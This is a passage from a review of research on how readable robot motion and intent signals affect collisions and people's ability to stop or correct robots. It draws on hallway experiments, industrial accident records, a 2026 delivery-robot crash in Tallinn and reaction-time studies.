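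*Unclogging Our Arteries* (Hart, Mirsky and colleagues, 2019) went further and studied physical contact, though between people. In a busy student building at the University of Texas at Austin, two researchers walked straight toward oncoming pedestrians, sometimes looking where they were about to go and sometimes looking the other way, while a third noted what happened.

When the researchers looked where they were going, 13 of 43 meetings (30 percent) ended in a conflict. When they looked the opposite way, 36 of 73 did (49 percent), a statistically significant difference (p = .045). A conflict could be a bump, a brush or a quick sidestep to avoid contact.

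The increase came from sidesteps, which rose from 5 of 43 meetings with an honest look to 24 of 73 with a misleading one. Physical contact, brushes and bumps combined, did not increase. It happened in 8 meetings (19 percent) after an honest look and 12 (16 percent) after a misleading one. All three of the harder bumps followed a misleading look, but with so few, chance could easily explain that. People who misread the other person mostly recovered, so counting conflicts as collisions would have overestimated the danger.

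The observer was one of the researchers and could see where the walkers were looking, which may have influenced what counted as a quick sidestep. The walkers also knew which way they were supposed to look, and could have caused some of the sidesteps themselves.

Hart and colleagues then tested a robot in a hallway 1.85 metres wide. The robot always moved to its left, although people in North America usually pass on the right. In trial runs, this led to a conflict every time. The robot signalled its move with blinking lights or with an animated head on a screen that turned toward the side it would take. It signalled when the person was 4 metres away and began to move over at 2.75 metres. The researchers chose the second distance so that anyone who waited for the robot to move would probably be too late. Each person met the robot only once.

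All 11 people who saw the lights came into conflict with the robot, compared with 8 of the 16 who saw the head turn. The printed statistics give two different results for this comparison, but the counts are convincing enough. If both signals worked equally well, all eight people who avoided conflict would be in the head-turn group only about six times in a thousand. The lights gave no visible benefit, which agrees with an earlier test, described in *Interaction and Autonomy in RoboCup@Home and Building-Wide Intelligence* (2018), in which people didn't understand the robot's turn signals either.

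These rates are a poor guide to how often such a robot normally gets in people's way, because the researchers made it pass on the side people don't expect. The study is still the better test of misreading, since the robot moved the same way in both groups and only the signal differed. The head turn might have worked better with more time. It took 1.5 seconds, but someone walking at an ordinary pace closes the gap from 4 to 2.75 metres in about one second, even if the robot is standing still, so the robot had begun to move over before its head finished turning.

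### What accident records can show

Accident records include injuries, which experiments lack, but they seldom establish what the victim expected the robot to do. Larry Layne's *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023) found 41 deaths involving robots in the official US register of fatal work injuries. In 78 percent of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, and many of these workers were doing maintenance. Most of the robots (83 percent) were fixed in place, so the data have little bearing on mobile robots in corridors or on pavements.

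The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) warns that many robot accidents happen during programming, maintenance, testing and setup. At those times, people are inside the space a fence normally keeps them out of.

Investigators often describe the robot's movement in such accidents as unexpected, but the causes can be quite different. In one of OSHA's examples, an arm moved erratically during programming and hit the operator. Its movement didn't reflect an intention that anyone could have read. In another, a colleague accidentally switched on a robot while someone was servicing it. Until then, the robot had no upcoming movement to signal. Legibility matters when the robot moves as programmed but the person expected something else.

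The clearest case is a robot that is waiting. An arm holding still until a sensor detects a part looks just like an arm that someone has switched off. A worker sees the line standing still, goes in and clears the jam. The repair lets the sensor detect that everything is in place, which starts the arm's next movement.

In June 2016, a 20-year-old worker died in much this way at Ajin USA, a car-parts factory in Alabama. According to the US Department of Labor, the line had stopped, and she and three colleagues went into a robot station to clear a sensor fault. The robot restarted abruptly and crushed her. The department faulted the company for not making sure that workers cut the power and locked it off before going in. We can't tell from this whether she thought the robot was off or knew it might restart.

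Legible motion doesn't help people predict what a stationary robot will do, because there is no motion to read. If an arm is waiting for a sensor to clear, only an intent signal could show that it will move as soon as that happens. Locking off the power protects people better than a signal, because it works whether or not anyone notices or understands the signal.

*Alternative Modes of Interaction in Proximal Human-in-the-Loop Operation of Robots* attributes four deaths to misaligned intentions. Four is certainly not too high as a count of deaths. The paper names two cases, one at a Ford factory in Michigan in 1979 and one at a Volkswagen factory in Baunatal, Germany, in 2015, and relies on a 2015 text from a robotics laboratory at Brown University.

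At Ford, a robot struck and killed Robert Williams while he was fetching parts from a storage rack that it also served. His family sued the manufacturer, arguing that the system lacked safety measures such as an alarm to warn people that the robot was near. Such an alarm would have signaled the robot's intent, so his death may fit the claim that unreadable motion raises the risk of collision. But it also fits a simpler explanation, that Williams was in the robot's working area while it was running.

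A contractor at Volkswagen was helping to install a robot inside its safety cage when it grabbed him and pressed him against a metal plate. The company blamed human error. The paper doesn't say whether the contractor thought the robot was off, whether someone else started it, or whether he could have escaped with a second's warning.

Nearly every such accident involves misaligned intentions in the loose sense that the robot was going to move to where the person was going to be, but this doesn't show how to prevent the next death. The paper gives no evidence for the stronger claim that the victims would have lived had the robot's intention been easier to read, and the two cases it names support the use of fences and power locks at least as strongly as they support legible motion.

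### The delivery robot in Tallinn

A recent crash on a public street is easier to examine. At about six in the evening on 26 October 2026, a delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn, Estonia, against a red light. A bus driver braked sharply, standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were hurt, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026). The bus still hit the robot and pushed it across the road, according to the bus camera footage described in Kaper's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* (2026).

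Starship Technologies, which developed the robot, blamed a misread traffic signal. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents, lists the company's reasons as poor light, an illuminated advertisement, and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. *送货无人车闯红灯致9人受伤，Starship公司甩锅广告牌、否认肇事逃逸* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that the company said the robot's light sensor had not worked properly. These explanations come from the company, and the register's entry is based on press reports, not on a finding by a regulator or court. The city's transport company says the robot left before the police arrived, while Starship says the robot waited beside the road for several minutes.

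If Starship is right, the crash began with the software's mistake about the light, not with a person misreading the robot. The robot intended to cross and did. Making that intention easier to read would not have corrected the mistake.

But it might have given the driver more time. The transport company says that the driver and other road users had noticed the robot approaching, but they may not have known that it would drive onto the crossing. A driver who sees someone walking toward a red light expects them to stop at the kerb, and probably expects the same of a robot.

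Suppose the bus was travelling at 40 kilometres an hour. Braking hard, at 5 metres per second squared, it would stop in about 12 metres. Braking gently enough for standing passengers, at perhaps 1.5 metres per second squared, it would need about 41 metres. So the driver would have had to know to brake 29 metres sooner, which is 2.6 seconds at that speed. A robot moving at walking pace covers about 3.6 metres in that time.

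The robot's ordinary motion could hardly have given that much warning. A robot moving at 1.4 metres per second can stop comfortably within a metre, so until that last metre, one that will wait at the kerb looks the same as one that will cross. If delivery robots always began to slow 4 metres before a kerb where they meant to wait, drivers could tell early enough that a robot keeping its speed was going to cross, provided they knew this pattern and could see the robot clearly at dusk.

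A light showing that the robot was about to cross could also have helped, because it would have depended only on what the robot was set to do. If the light had instead indicated that the road was safe to cross, it would have repeated the software's mistake and might have drawn pedestrians into the road.

An investigator could use the video and the robot's log to check whether unreadable motion contributed to the crash, by comparing when the software committed to crossing with when the driver began to brake. If three seconds passed between them, a readable intention might have spared the passengers. If the robot committed only at the kerb, it had no intention to show any sooner. Until someone publishes those times, the crash is evidence of a perception failure, with a possible contribution from poor legibility.

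This crash also shows that counting only the people struck by robots misses those hurt indirectly. The robot hit nobody, but up to nine people were hurt because a driver had to react to it at the last moment.

### When sensors stop the robot anyway

Many mobile robots stop automatically when someone gets close. A manufacturer might therefore argue that it hardly matters whether people can tell what the robots are about to do, since a wrong guess ends in a harmless stop.

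In their hallway experiment, Hart and colleagues defined a conflict as the person and the robot coming within one metre of each other, because the robot's software halts it at that distance. With the blinking lights, this happened in all 11 meetings. An injury report would have missed these conflicts because the robot made a safety stop each time. The researchers had seen the same thing with robots in their own building, where the most common conflict was a person and a robot stopping in front of each other. The robot might then give up and choose a different route.

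In *Can I Just Pass by?* (2020), Bergman, Bedaf and colleagues had 30 people walk toward a mock transport robot. The robot drove straight at half of them and stopped, and it curved to its right to pass the other half. People who met the curving robot rated their experience and the robot's legibility higher, but not its predictability. The higher ratings may partly reflect relief at not having to walk around the robot, since it blocked the way when it stopped.

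Stopping also protects people less than it seems to. If a robot moving at 1.4 metres per second and a person walking at 1.1 head straight towards each other, they close a one-metre gap in 0.4 seconds. The robot may stop in time, but the person is still moving and can walk into it or trip over it. Stopping can also be the wrong response, such as when the robot is halfway across a road. An emergency stop also hurt the Tallinn passengers, although the bus made that stop rather than the robot.

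Sensors fail too. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in Arizona, a 73-year-old woman is suing Starship, alleging that one of its robots knocked her down and rammed her repeatedly as she tried to get up. If that is what happened, the robot did not respond properly to a person directly in front of it, and clearer motion would have done little to help her once she was on the ground.

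Safety stops are a convenient measure for anyone who already runs a robot, because the robot can log every one. If it meets people head-on 20 times a day and stops in half of those meetings, about 55 meetings with the old behaviour and 55 with a new one would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop to a quarter of meetings. That would take roughly three days for each behaviour. Because the same employees will meet the robot repeatedly, two weeks of each would be more reliable, with the two behaviours alternating from day to day so that growing familiarity doesn't favour whichever comes last.

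Someone should also watch a sample of the stops on video, because a robot that halts for a pillar or a swinging door has a sensor problem. The number of stops can also fall because staff have started to avoid the corridor, so the log should include how often the robot meets people as well as how often it stops.

Frequent stops can bring back the collision risk that the sensors were meant to remove. A manager whose robot keeps halting in front of people may ask for a smaller safety distance, such as half a metre instead of one. The robot will then stop less often and finish more deliveries, but people will misread it as often as before and have half as much room to recover.

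## Testing whether people can stop or correct the robot in time

A safety sensor can halt a robot that comes too close to someone, but it can't detect that the robot is about to pack the wrong medicine. A person has to notice the mistake and intervene. A stop button within reach gives that person control only if they recognise the mistake before the robot has finished making it.

### The time budget for a stop

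To stop a robot in time, a person has to recognise that it is about to do the wrong thing, decide to intervene and press the button, and the robot then has to brake. Suppose an arm will reach the wrong object 2.0 seconds after it starts to move. The person needs 0.7 seconds to decide and press, and the arm needs 0.3 seconds to halt. The person therefore has to recognise the error within 1.0 second of the arm starting to move.

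Two people with the same stop button each take 0.7 seconds to press it once they recognise what the robot intends. The one who recognises this after 0.8 seconds presses the button at 1.5 seconds, and the arm halts at 1.8, just short of the object. The one who needs 1.4 seconds presses it at 2.1, when the arm has already reached the object.

The legibility formula can be used to estimate roughly how much the arm's path could matter. In the earlier calculation, the gripper moved toward cup B either directly or by swinging out to the right first. Suppose the person wanted cup A and recognises the error once they are 75 percent sure the gripper is heading for B. If each reach takes 2.0 seconds at a steady speed, they recognise it after 1.23 seconds on the direct path, which is too late to stop the arm, and after 0.80 seconds on the bent path, which leaves enough time.

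But that calculation treats both cups as equally likely, and a supervisor usually has good reason to expect the arm to pick the right one. If the arm picks the wrong cup one time in ten, the supervisor starts out only 10 percent sure of B and doesn't reach 75 percent until about 1.9 seconds, whichever path the arm takes. To press as early as before, the supervisor would have to act when only 25 percent sure, while the arm still seems likely to be right. Rare errors may therefore be hard to stop even when the motion is legible.

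Slowing the arm down helps too, because the person still needs only 0.7 seconds to react. Suppose recognition depends on how much of the path the person has seen, and the arm still needs 0.3 seconds to halt. If people recognise the error 70 percent of the way along, the reach has to last at least 3.3 seconds to leave the one second needed to react and halt the arm. If they recognise it at 40 percent, 1.7 seconds is enough, so the more readable arm could move about twice as fast.

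### Missed stops and needless stops

An experiment has to count both missed stops, where the person fails to halt a wrong action in time, and needless stops, where the person halts a correct action. If it counted only missed stops, someone who halted every action would appear to make no mistakes.

Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, used signal detection theory to analyse the choice of whether to stop the robot. The theory separates sensitivity, which is how well people can tell dangerous movements from safe ones, from how much suspicion they need before they press stop. Instructions can make people press more readily, but if their sensitivity stays the same, they will make more needless stops as they miss fewer dangerous movements. Helander and colleagues warn that people may wait too long if restarting the robot is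 a nuisance or if they feel pressure to keep the line moving.

An unreadable robot lowers people's sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell wrong reaches from right ones, so it can increase both misses and false alarms. If right and wrong reaches look the same for the first second, people who wait until they are sure will miss wrong reaches, and people who stop the robot on a suspicion will halt correct ones.

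When errors are rare, needless stops can easily outnumber useful ones. If 10 of 1,000 reaches are wrong and a supervisor needlessly stops 5 percent of the others, there will be about 50 needless stops and at most 10 useful ones. After a few shifts, many supervisors would probably start to wait longer before stopping the robot.

Safety researchers have often measured how far a robot arm travels before someone stops it, but an average distance can leave out the cases in which nobody pressed the button. *A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast* reports, for nine men, both how far an industrial arm overran its expected stopping point before they halted it and how often they failed to respond.

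### Seeing the arm's path before it moves

*Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, 2017) tested whether 32 people could tell in advance if a robot arm would hit blocks on a table. They judged the same 14 movements in three conditions. First they watched the arm move and pressed a stop button if they expected a collision. In the other two conditions, the arm stayed still and people saw its planned path, either on a monitor or through a headset that drew the arm's future positions over the real table.

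People were right 76 percent of the time with the headset, 66 percent with the monitor and 60 percent when they watched the moving arm. The headset was significantly better than both alternatives, while the monitor was not significantly better than simply watching (p = .065). Many participants found it cumbersome to change the monitor's viewpoint with a mouse and keyboard, whereas with the headset they could walk around the table.

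Sensitivity averaged 1.79 with the headset, 0.94 with the monitor and 0.82 for people watching the arm. Under the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, these figures imply that people watching the arm would have to stop about 80 percent of safe movements to miss only 5 percent of collisions. With the headset, they would have to reject about 44 percent, which is much better but still a lot.

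Everyone watched the moving arm first, so practice may explain some of the headset's advantage over that condition. It can't explain the headset's advantage over the monitor, because Rosen and colleagues alternated the order of those two conditions. All the movements also had the same start and end points, so people knew where the arm was going and only had to judge whether it would hit the blocks on the way. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about an arm that is heading for the wrong object.

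The bigger limitation is time. People took an average of 12.0 seconds to judge a movement with the headset and 19.4 seconds with the monitor, a reduction of 38 percent rather than the 62 percent stated in the paper. Both times are too long for stopping an arm during a two-second reach. The result supports letting people approve a movement before it starts, when there is no time limit. That would suit rare or risky movements, but checking 1,000 reaches a shift at 12 seconds each would take more than three hours.

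### How quickly people react to a robot's errors

Experiments on emergency stops have produced much shorter times. Helander and colleagues describe a 1984 experiment by Sugimoto and others in which people pressed a button to make a robot arm rise, but it moved toward them instead. They hit the stop button after 0.53 seconds on average. Someone two standard deviations slower would need 1.42 seconds. In that time, an arm moving at 14 centimetres per second would travel about 20 centimetres. At 25 centimetres per second, the limit for slow-speed operation in the American standard of the time, it would travel 36 centimetres. A person programming the robot might have their face only 20 to 30 centimetres from it.

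In a pilot experiment, Helander and colleagues had nine men watch a robot arm move back and forth and press a button whenever it went past its usual turning point. They took about 0.40 seconds to react when the arm moved at 15 centimetres per second and 0.25 seconds at 45. The faster movement was easier to notice, but the arm still travelled 10.9 centimetres before it stopped, compared with 6 at the slower speed.

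These men knew exactly what error to expect and had nothing else to do. Beauchamp (1989), in *A study of human performance*, found that a robot arm travelled further before people stopped it when they had a more demanding task to do at the same time, when the light was dim, or when the unexpected movement began at the edge of their vision. He recommended that robots without a dead-man switch, a control that stops the machine when the person lets go, move no faster than 17 centimetres per second when people work close to them.

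Pressing the button takes up a small part of the total time needed to stop a robot. In *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants* (Collins, 1989), 12 men rested their fingers on a touch pad while they watched a robot work, then lifted them and pressed a stop button when the arm moved erratically. Moving the hand took between 0.11 and 0.17 seconds, depending on the size and position of the button, so the best button saved about 0.06 seconds over the worst. That saving is useful, but in the invented example, the slower person recognised the error 0.6 seconds later than the faster one, a difference ten times as large.

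People take far longer to report a robot's error when they have their own work to do and haven't been told to watch for a particular fault. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, had 28 people build a small bench with a robot arm that handed them pipes, and then direct it in packing objects into boxes. The arm's errors included taking a pipe of the wrong colour and putting a jar of nuts in the box for office supplies. Half of the participants could respond to an error only by telling the robot about it. On average, their reports came 11.2 seconds after the error in the building task and 6.7 seconds after it in the packing task.

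For the other half, the robot also monitored facial expressions and speech. If it detected a possible reaction to an error, it paused and asked a question such as whether everything was going to plan. This cut the averages to 9.0 and 4.8 seconds. People's faces and remarks revealed errors about two seconds before spoken reports did in the building task, but not in the packing task. In both tasks, people also reported errors sooner themselves with the robot that asked questions.

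These delays include more than the time people took to recognise a mistake. One participant felt uncomfortable telling the robot it had done something wrong, and another hadn't planned to report an error because the robot might not be able to fix it. Such people may recognise a mistake immediately and still take several seconds to decide whether to mention it. Nothing in the experiment was urgent, so they had time to hesitate.

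Delays were even longer in a public building. For *Signal or 'Noise'*, Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026) left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and recorded 49 people using it. The robot made 43 errors, such as dropping a coffee capsule or failing to press the machine's button, and people visibly reacted to 42 of them. The first reaction came an average of 18.8 seconds after the error became visible. The standard deviation was 36.6 seconds, so a few very late reactions probably account for much of that average. People used their phones in 38 percent of the interactions and looked away from the robot in 56 percent.

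| Source | What people were doing | What the time covers | Average (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins | Watching for erratic movements | Hand leaving the pad to button press | 0.11–0.17 |
| Helander and colleagues | Watching for an overrun | Start of overrun to button press | 0.25–0.40 |
| Sugimoto and others (1984) | Steering the arm by button | Start of wrong movement to button press | 0.53 |
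| Stiber and colleagues | Building or packing with the arm | Error to spoken report | 6.7–11.2 |
| Stiber and colleagues | Waiting for coffee | Error becoming visible to first reaction | 18.8 |

The rows of the table differ in much more than attention. A jar of nuts in the wrong box threatens nobody, while an arm coming toward someone's face is alarming even if they don't know what it was supposed to do. But the table still suggests that a company shouldn't assume a worker who is busy with something else will react as quickly as people do in a laboratory test of stop buttons.

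Some people also mistook the coffee robot's tight grip on the cups for an error, though the researchers had programmed it to hold them that way. If the robot had had a stop button, people would probably also have pressed it when nothing was wrong. People physically helped the robot after 44 percent of the errors, and some of this help caused further errors because the robot couldn't detect what they had done.

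Recognising an error late can also be dangerous because a person close to the arm may flinch. *Expectable Motion Unit* (2021) describes an experiment with 29 people that linked a robot's speed and distance to how often it startled or surprised them into a rapid involuntary movement. A person who flinches may hit something, and is not pressing a stop button during that movement.

### Automation surprises in the cockpit

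In the 1990s, the human-factors researchers Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied a similar problem in aviation called *automation surprises*, in which an aircraft's automatic systems do something the crew did not expect. An autopilot has several modes, and the same setting can have a different effect in each. In 1992, an Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. One likely explanation is that the crew meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode where the same digits meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute.

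The crew had working controls and could have levelled off at any time if they had realised what the aircraft was doing. The cockpit display also showed which mode was active. In later simulator experiments that tracked pilots' eyes, the pilots often failed to notice mode changes on the display. People could miss a robot's intent signal in the same way, even if it is accurate and easy to understand.

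The comparison with aviation has limits. Pilots train for years and often have minutes to notice that something is wrong, while a worker next to a robot arm may have one second and a bystander has no training. Pilots learn the autopilot's state mainly from instruments, but people can see a robot move, and its movement can reveal its intention. A robot's supervisor can also often halt the machine, whereas a pilot has to take over and fly. Aviation research gives good reason to believe that skilled people with working controls can fail to intervene because they don't know what a machine is set to do, but we can't use it to estimate how many wrong reaches people could stop if the arm were more legible.

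### Correcting the robot

Stopping a robot can prevent the wrong action, but to get the right one, a person has to know what the robot is trying to do or what it has misunderstood. People teaching the humanoid Leonardo to recognise buttons could correct it quickly when its gaze showed that it had the wrong button in mind. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that seeing a robot's intent helps people correct it earlier, though only 18 people took part.

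*Expressing Robot Incapability* (Kwon, Huang and Dragan, 2018) deals with robots that cannot complete a task. If a robot grips a cup that is too heavy and then stops, someone watching can't easily tell whether it has crashed, is waiting for permission or can't lift the cup. The researchers' software keeps the hand on the cup and moves the rest of the body in the direction the hand would have gone. The elbow rises, sinks back and rises again, so the robot seems to be straining to lift the cup.

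In an online study, 120 people watched videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks, such as lifting a cup, pushing a shelf that wouldn't move or opening a locked cabinet. Half saw the expressive motion, and half saw the robot go back and repeat the failed action. Of those who saw the expressive motion, 95 percent picked the correct goal from four options, compared with 60 percent of those who saw the repeated failures. The expressive motion also helped people identify why the robot had failed. The improvement was largest for the two pushing tasks, where a hand resting on a shelf gives little indication of what the robot is trying to do.

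After seeing both versions, people said they would be more willing to help the expressive robot, but nobody in the experiment had to help it or stop it. The method also works only when the software has detected the failure. If the arm is reaching for the wrong cup and the software detects no error, the robot won't signal one, and this is when a person most needs to intervene. Kwon and colleagues add that the method doesn't cover failures of grasping or perception.

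Liu and colleagues' work on legible shared autonomy comes closer to that case. It is meant for people with limited movement, who steer a robot arm with a joystick while software guesses which object they want and helps the arm reach it. The legible version compares possible movements many times a second and favours those that would make little sense for reaching another object, rather than following the shortest path. If the software guesses wrong, the person should be able to see this early and steer away.

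Fifteen people tried both versions on a real arm, with two small boxes eight centimetres apart. With legible help, they used 27 percent less joystick input and rated the robot's behaviour as more intuitive (8.25 out of 10, compared with 5.08). Each reach took 12 percent longer, 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. In the earlier screen-based experiment, people felt that the software understood their intention in only 38 of 100 trials with shortest-path help, but in nearly all trials with legible help.

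These results show that people do less steering when they can see that the software has correctly guessed what they want. They do not show whether people correct the software sooner when it has guessed wrong, and Liu and colleagues did not test cases where it was confident in a wrong guess. They acknowledge that legible help could make a wrong guess harder to ignore.

The software might also be hard to override, because it shares control with the person. The person's share of the command is normally 60 percent, but it can fall to 20 percent as the software's confidence in the goal rises and the arm gets closer to it. If the person then pushed the joystick straight back at full speed, the arm would still move toward the wrong box at three-fifths of full speed. Pushing back also lowers the software's confidence, which should return control to the person, but the experiments did not measure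 how long this takes. Letting go of the joystick makes the problem worse because the software then takes over completely, whereas people used to dead-man switches would expect the arm to stop.

On a street, it may be nobody's job to correct a robot. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, mention a delivery robot that hesitated in front of police tape in 2022 and then drove through it into a crime scene, confusing onlookers. They built a robot that asks bystanders for help when it is uncertain. A pair of binocular-like lenses flips open on top. Anyone who bends down to look through them sees a picture of the obstacle, a description of the problem and a request for help, and can answer by speaking.

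Yu and colleagues tested the robot at three places over nine days, secretly steering it by remote control and making it get stuck in front of ambiguous obstacles. In the first few days, most people walked past without paying much attention. The team added a flagpole that waved and pointed, which did not get many more people involved, and then a two-note beep. They had avoided spoken requests so that nobody would feel obliged to help, so a more insistent robot might do better. Still, a robot that depends on bystanders to correct it has to be able to wait safely until somebody comes, which was possible at the police tape but would not be halfway across a road.

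### Detecting errors from brain signals

Some researchers hope to skip the steps of deciding and pressing. When people perceive an error, their brain's electrical activity changes in a characteristic way within about half a second, and electrodes on the scalp can detect this. A computer could then stop the robot before the person moves a finger.

Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026), in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, reviewed 13 articles on the idea, all based on laboratory work. Average detection accuracy ranged from 54 to 87 percent. The lowest figure comes from a test with only two people, who supervised a robot choosing where to drill. In another experiment, a robot arm crushed or dropped an object or moved unexpectedly, and the researchers tried to recognise these emergencies from the participants' brain signals. They analysed the recordings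 afterwards, so the signals never stopped the robot.

Even a detector with the best accuracy would cause many needless stops in ordinary work. In most of these experiments, the robot made a mistake in 20 to 35 percent of trials. Suppose a detector is right 87 percent of the time, both when the robot errs and when it doesn't. If 300 of 1,000 movements are wrong, it catches 261 errors and causes 91 needless stops. If only 10 are wrong, it catches about 9 and causes about 129 needless stops.

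The signal also depends on the person noticing the error. In the invented example, a system that starts braking the arm half a second after the person recognises the error would save 0.2 seconds over a button, but the person who took 1.4 seconds to recognise it would still be too late. Achanccaray and colleagues report that the signal weakens when people have a high mental workload or get bored, and both are common among people who supervise machines.

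### An experiment on stopping a wrong reach

There is little direct evidence that people have less control over a robot when they can't read its intentions. None of these experiments changed only how readable a robot's motion was and then measured whether people stopped its mistakes in time. An experiment that did this could use the arm and the two cups. A list on the table shows which cup the arm should fetch next, and a supervisor with a stop button checks each of 200 reaches against the list. On ten of the reaches, the arm goes for the wrong cup. One group of supervisors sees direct reaches and another sees legible ones, all lasting 2.0 seconds. A third group sees direct reaches with a lamp that shows the chosen cup as the arm starts to move.

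The supervisors rest a finger on a touch pad and lift it when they notice an error, as in Collins's experiment. Collins started his timer only when the finger left the pad. If the experimenter also records when the arm started moving, they can separate the times for noticing, pressing and braking, although the noticing time will include some of the time for deciding. Supervisors should also have other work to do, such as sorting the cups that the arm delivers, because someone who only watches the arm will react unusually fast.

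The main results would be the share of wrong reaches that people stopped before the gripper touched the cup, and the number of needless stops per 100 correct reaches. The arm should sometimes take an odd route to the right cup, such as around an obstacle, so that people have a reason to stop a correct reach.

The experimenter should analyse the first robot error each person sees separately, since only that one comes as a real surprise. If half of the people stopped the robot in time when its reaches were direct, and 70 percent did when they were legible, the experiment would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is far more than the nine or twelve people in the old stop-button experiments, but fewer than have taken part in some online studies of legibility.

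Some of the errors should involve no wrong intention, such as a gripper letting go of the right cup halfway back, which legible motion can't help anyone foresee. If people in the legible group also stop the arm sooner after these errors, the swinging motion probably just made them watch more closely.

To test correction, the experimenter could replace the stop button with two keys, one for each cup, and record how soon the arm turns toward the correct cup. With shared autonomy, the software would have to deliberately make a few confident wrong guesses about the person's goal, and the experimenter would measure how long the person has to counter the robot's motion with the joystick.

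A company could try something similar with a robot it already has. With the workers' agreement, a technician would program a harmless wrong pick into an ordinary shift every week or two, without announcing the day. The robot's log would record whether anybody stopped the arm each time and how far it had moved by then. Getting many results would take months, but the errors would be about as rare and unexpected as real ones, and the workers who have to catch them would be doing their normal work.

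## Choosing what the robot should communicate, and checking the signal

Before adding a lamp to a robot or changing its path, a company should find out what the people around the robot need to know. Marlena Fraune and Ross Knepper studied this at Amazon, which was introducing robots that move carts through warehouse aisles its workers also use. *But where are you going* combines the findings about robot motion from five small studies there.

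### What warehouse workers asked for

In the first study, 24 workers, half of whom had already worked near such robots, discussed what they wanted from them. They wanted robots to stay 10 to 15 feet (3 to 4.6 metres) away, especially at higher speeds, and to slow to a gentle walking pace near people. They thought that when a robot and a person had to pass each other, priority should go to whichever had the heavier load, the more restricted view or less mobility. They also wanted robots to signal when people were nearby and the robot's intent was ambiguous, and suggested simple signals such as blinkers.

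One of the researchers then worked a shift moving carts by hand, with no robots present. Most walkways were only 1.2 to 1.8 metres wide, and a full cart nearly filled them. Workers judged from context where others were going. An empty pallet jack, for instance, was usually heading for the centre of the building and a full one for the loading doors. People with nothing to carry stepped aside for people with loads. People passed on whichever side had room, so hardly anyone favoured the right.

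These observations make some of the workers' requests hard to meet. A robot in an aisle 1.8 metres wide can't stay three metres from someone it is passing. To keep that distance, it would have to wait elsewhere until the person had gone, or take another route. A rule such as "always pass on the right" wouldn't make the robot predictable, since the workers follow no such rule.

In the next study, 16 people walked behind and toward a robot with turn lights, saying aloud what they noticed. When the robot stopped for no apparent reason, one of them concluded that it had good brakes and added, "I think it could stop for a person." The stop showed that the brakes worked, but the participant had no information about whether the robot could detect people. Someone who draws the same conclusion might step in front of a robot that can't detect them.

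The last two studies were about Proteus, a robot 20 centimetres high that drives under carts and lifts them. Eight workers and three managers discussed it in one study, and 20 people acted out encounters with it in the other. Participants wanted to know its immediate direction, any change of direction and its destination, and one suggested a sign on the back with the number of the drop-off point. They also wanted it to drive off-centre in the aisles, so that people could see at once which side to pass on.

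Most groups in the second Proteus study wanted the robot to stop briefly to show that it had detected someone. But these robots sometimes mistook reflections on the floor for objects, and their safety systems then slowed or stopped them. A worker who had learned that a stop means the robot has detected them would misread a stop caused by a reflection. To show that it has detected a person, a robot needs a signal that it never gives for any other reason.

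The answers also depended on what people thought a robot could do. Most participants first assumed that Proteus was too simple to take them into account, and were content to walk around it if it moved consistently. They asked for the right of way only after the researchers suggested that robots might become smarter. Nobody asked for legible motion. People playing the robot in a head-on meeting waved or pretended to flash a blinker instead of moving over early. Fraune and Knepper don't think this rules out legible motion, which people may use without being aware of it.

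Only one researcher sorted the comments into themes, and nobody had yet tried the recommendations on working robots. Fraune and Knepper warn that people may dislike what they asked for once they experience it. The studies are therefore more useful as a list of things to test than as a specification.

### Which intention to show, to whom and when

In *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent*, Pascher, Schneegass and colleagues (2023) reviewed 77 papers and found 172 messages that researchers had designed robots to give. Some showed where the robot was about to move. Others drew attention to the robot before it moved, showed its state (such as active or broken down), or asked a person to do something, such as open a door. The review distinguishes bystanders from collaborators, who share a task with the robot; observers, who oversee it; and coworkers, who work nearby on something else.

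The review catalogues what researchers have built, so a common type of signal isn't necessarily a good one. Designers can use it mainly as a reminder that one robot may need to show different things to different people. The robot should show the intention that bears on a decision the person has to make. Someone meeting Proteus in an aisle has to choose a side, so they need to know which side it will pass on. In the hallway experiment by Goyal and colleagues, showing the passing side also helped more than showing the destination. Someone choosing between two aisles can avoid the robot altogether if they know its destination. A supervisor needs to know which cart it is going to fetch, because nothing looks wrong when a robot drives perfectly to the wrong cart.

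Hellström and Bensch's *Understandable Robots* proposes a rule for when a robot should communicate. The robot acts to reduce the mismatch between its own state and its estimate of what the person believes about that state. For example, if a robot arm is about to take the right one of two cups and the person expects it to take the left, it should signal before reaching. It has no reason to signal which cup it will take when only one is left on the table.

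The robot has to estimate what the person believes, which is difficult. *Enhancing robot understandability* examines how people's behaviour can reveal mistaken beliefs, but someone who looks confused has already lost time. A designer can do much of this work in advance by running a prediction test on the robot's most common situations and adding signals where people often guess wrong.

Signals have costs too, so an occasional wrong guess may not justify one. A signal saves time when

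chance of a wrong guess × share of those guesses it corrects × time lost per error > time the signal takes

Suppose a spoken announcement delays the robot by one second, a wrong guess wastes 20 seconds, and the announcement corrects half of the wrong guesses. The announcement saves time only when people would otherwise guess wrong more than 10 percent of the time. Where a wrong guess could injure someone, comparing seconds makes no sense, and a much smaller chance of a wrong guess would justify the signal. The formula also leaves out the attention that signals require, so any signal that takes no time looks worthwhile.

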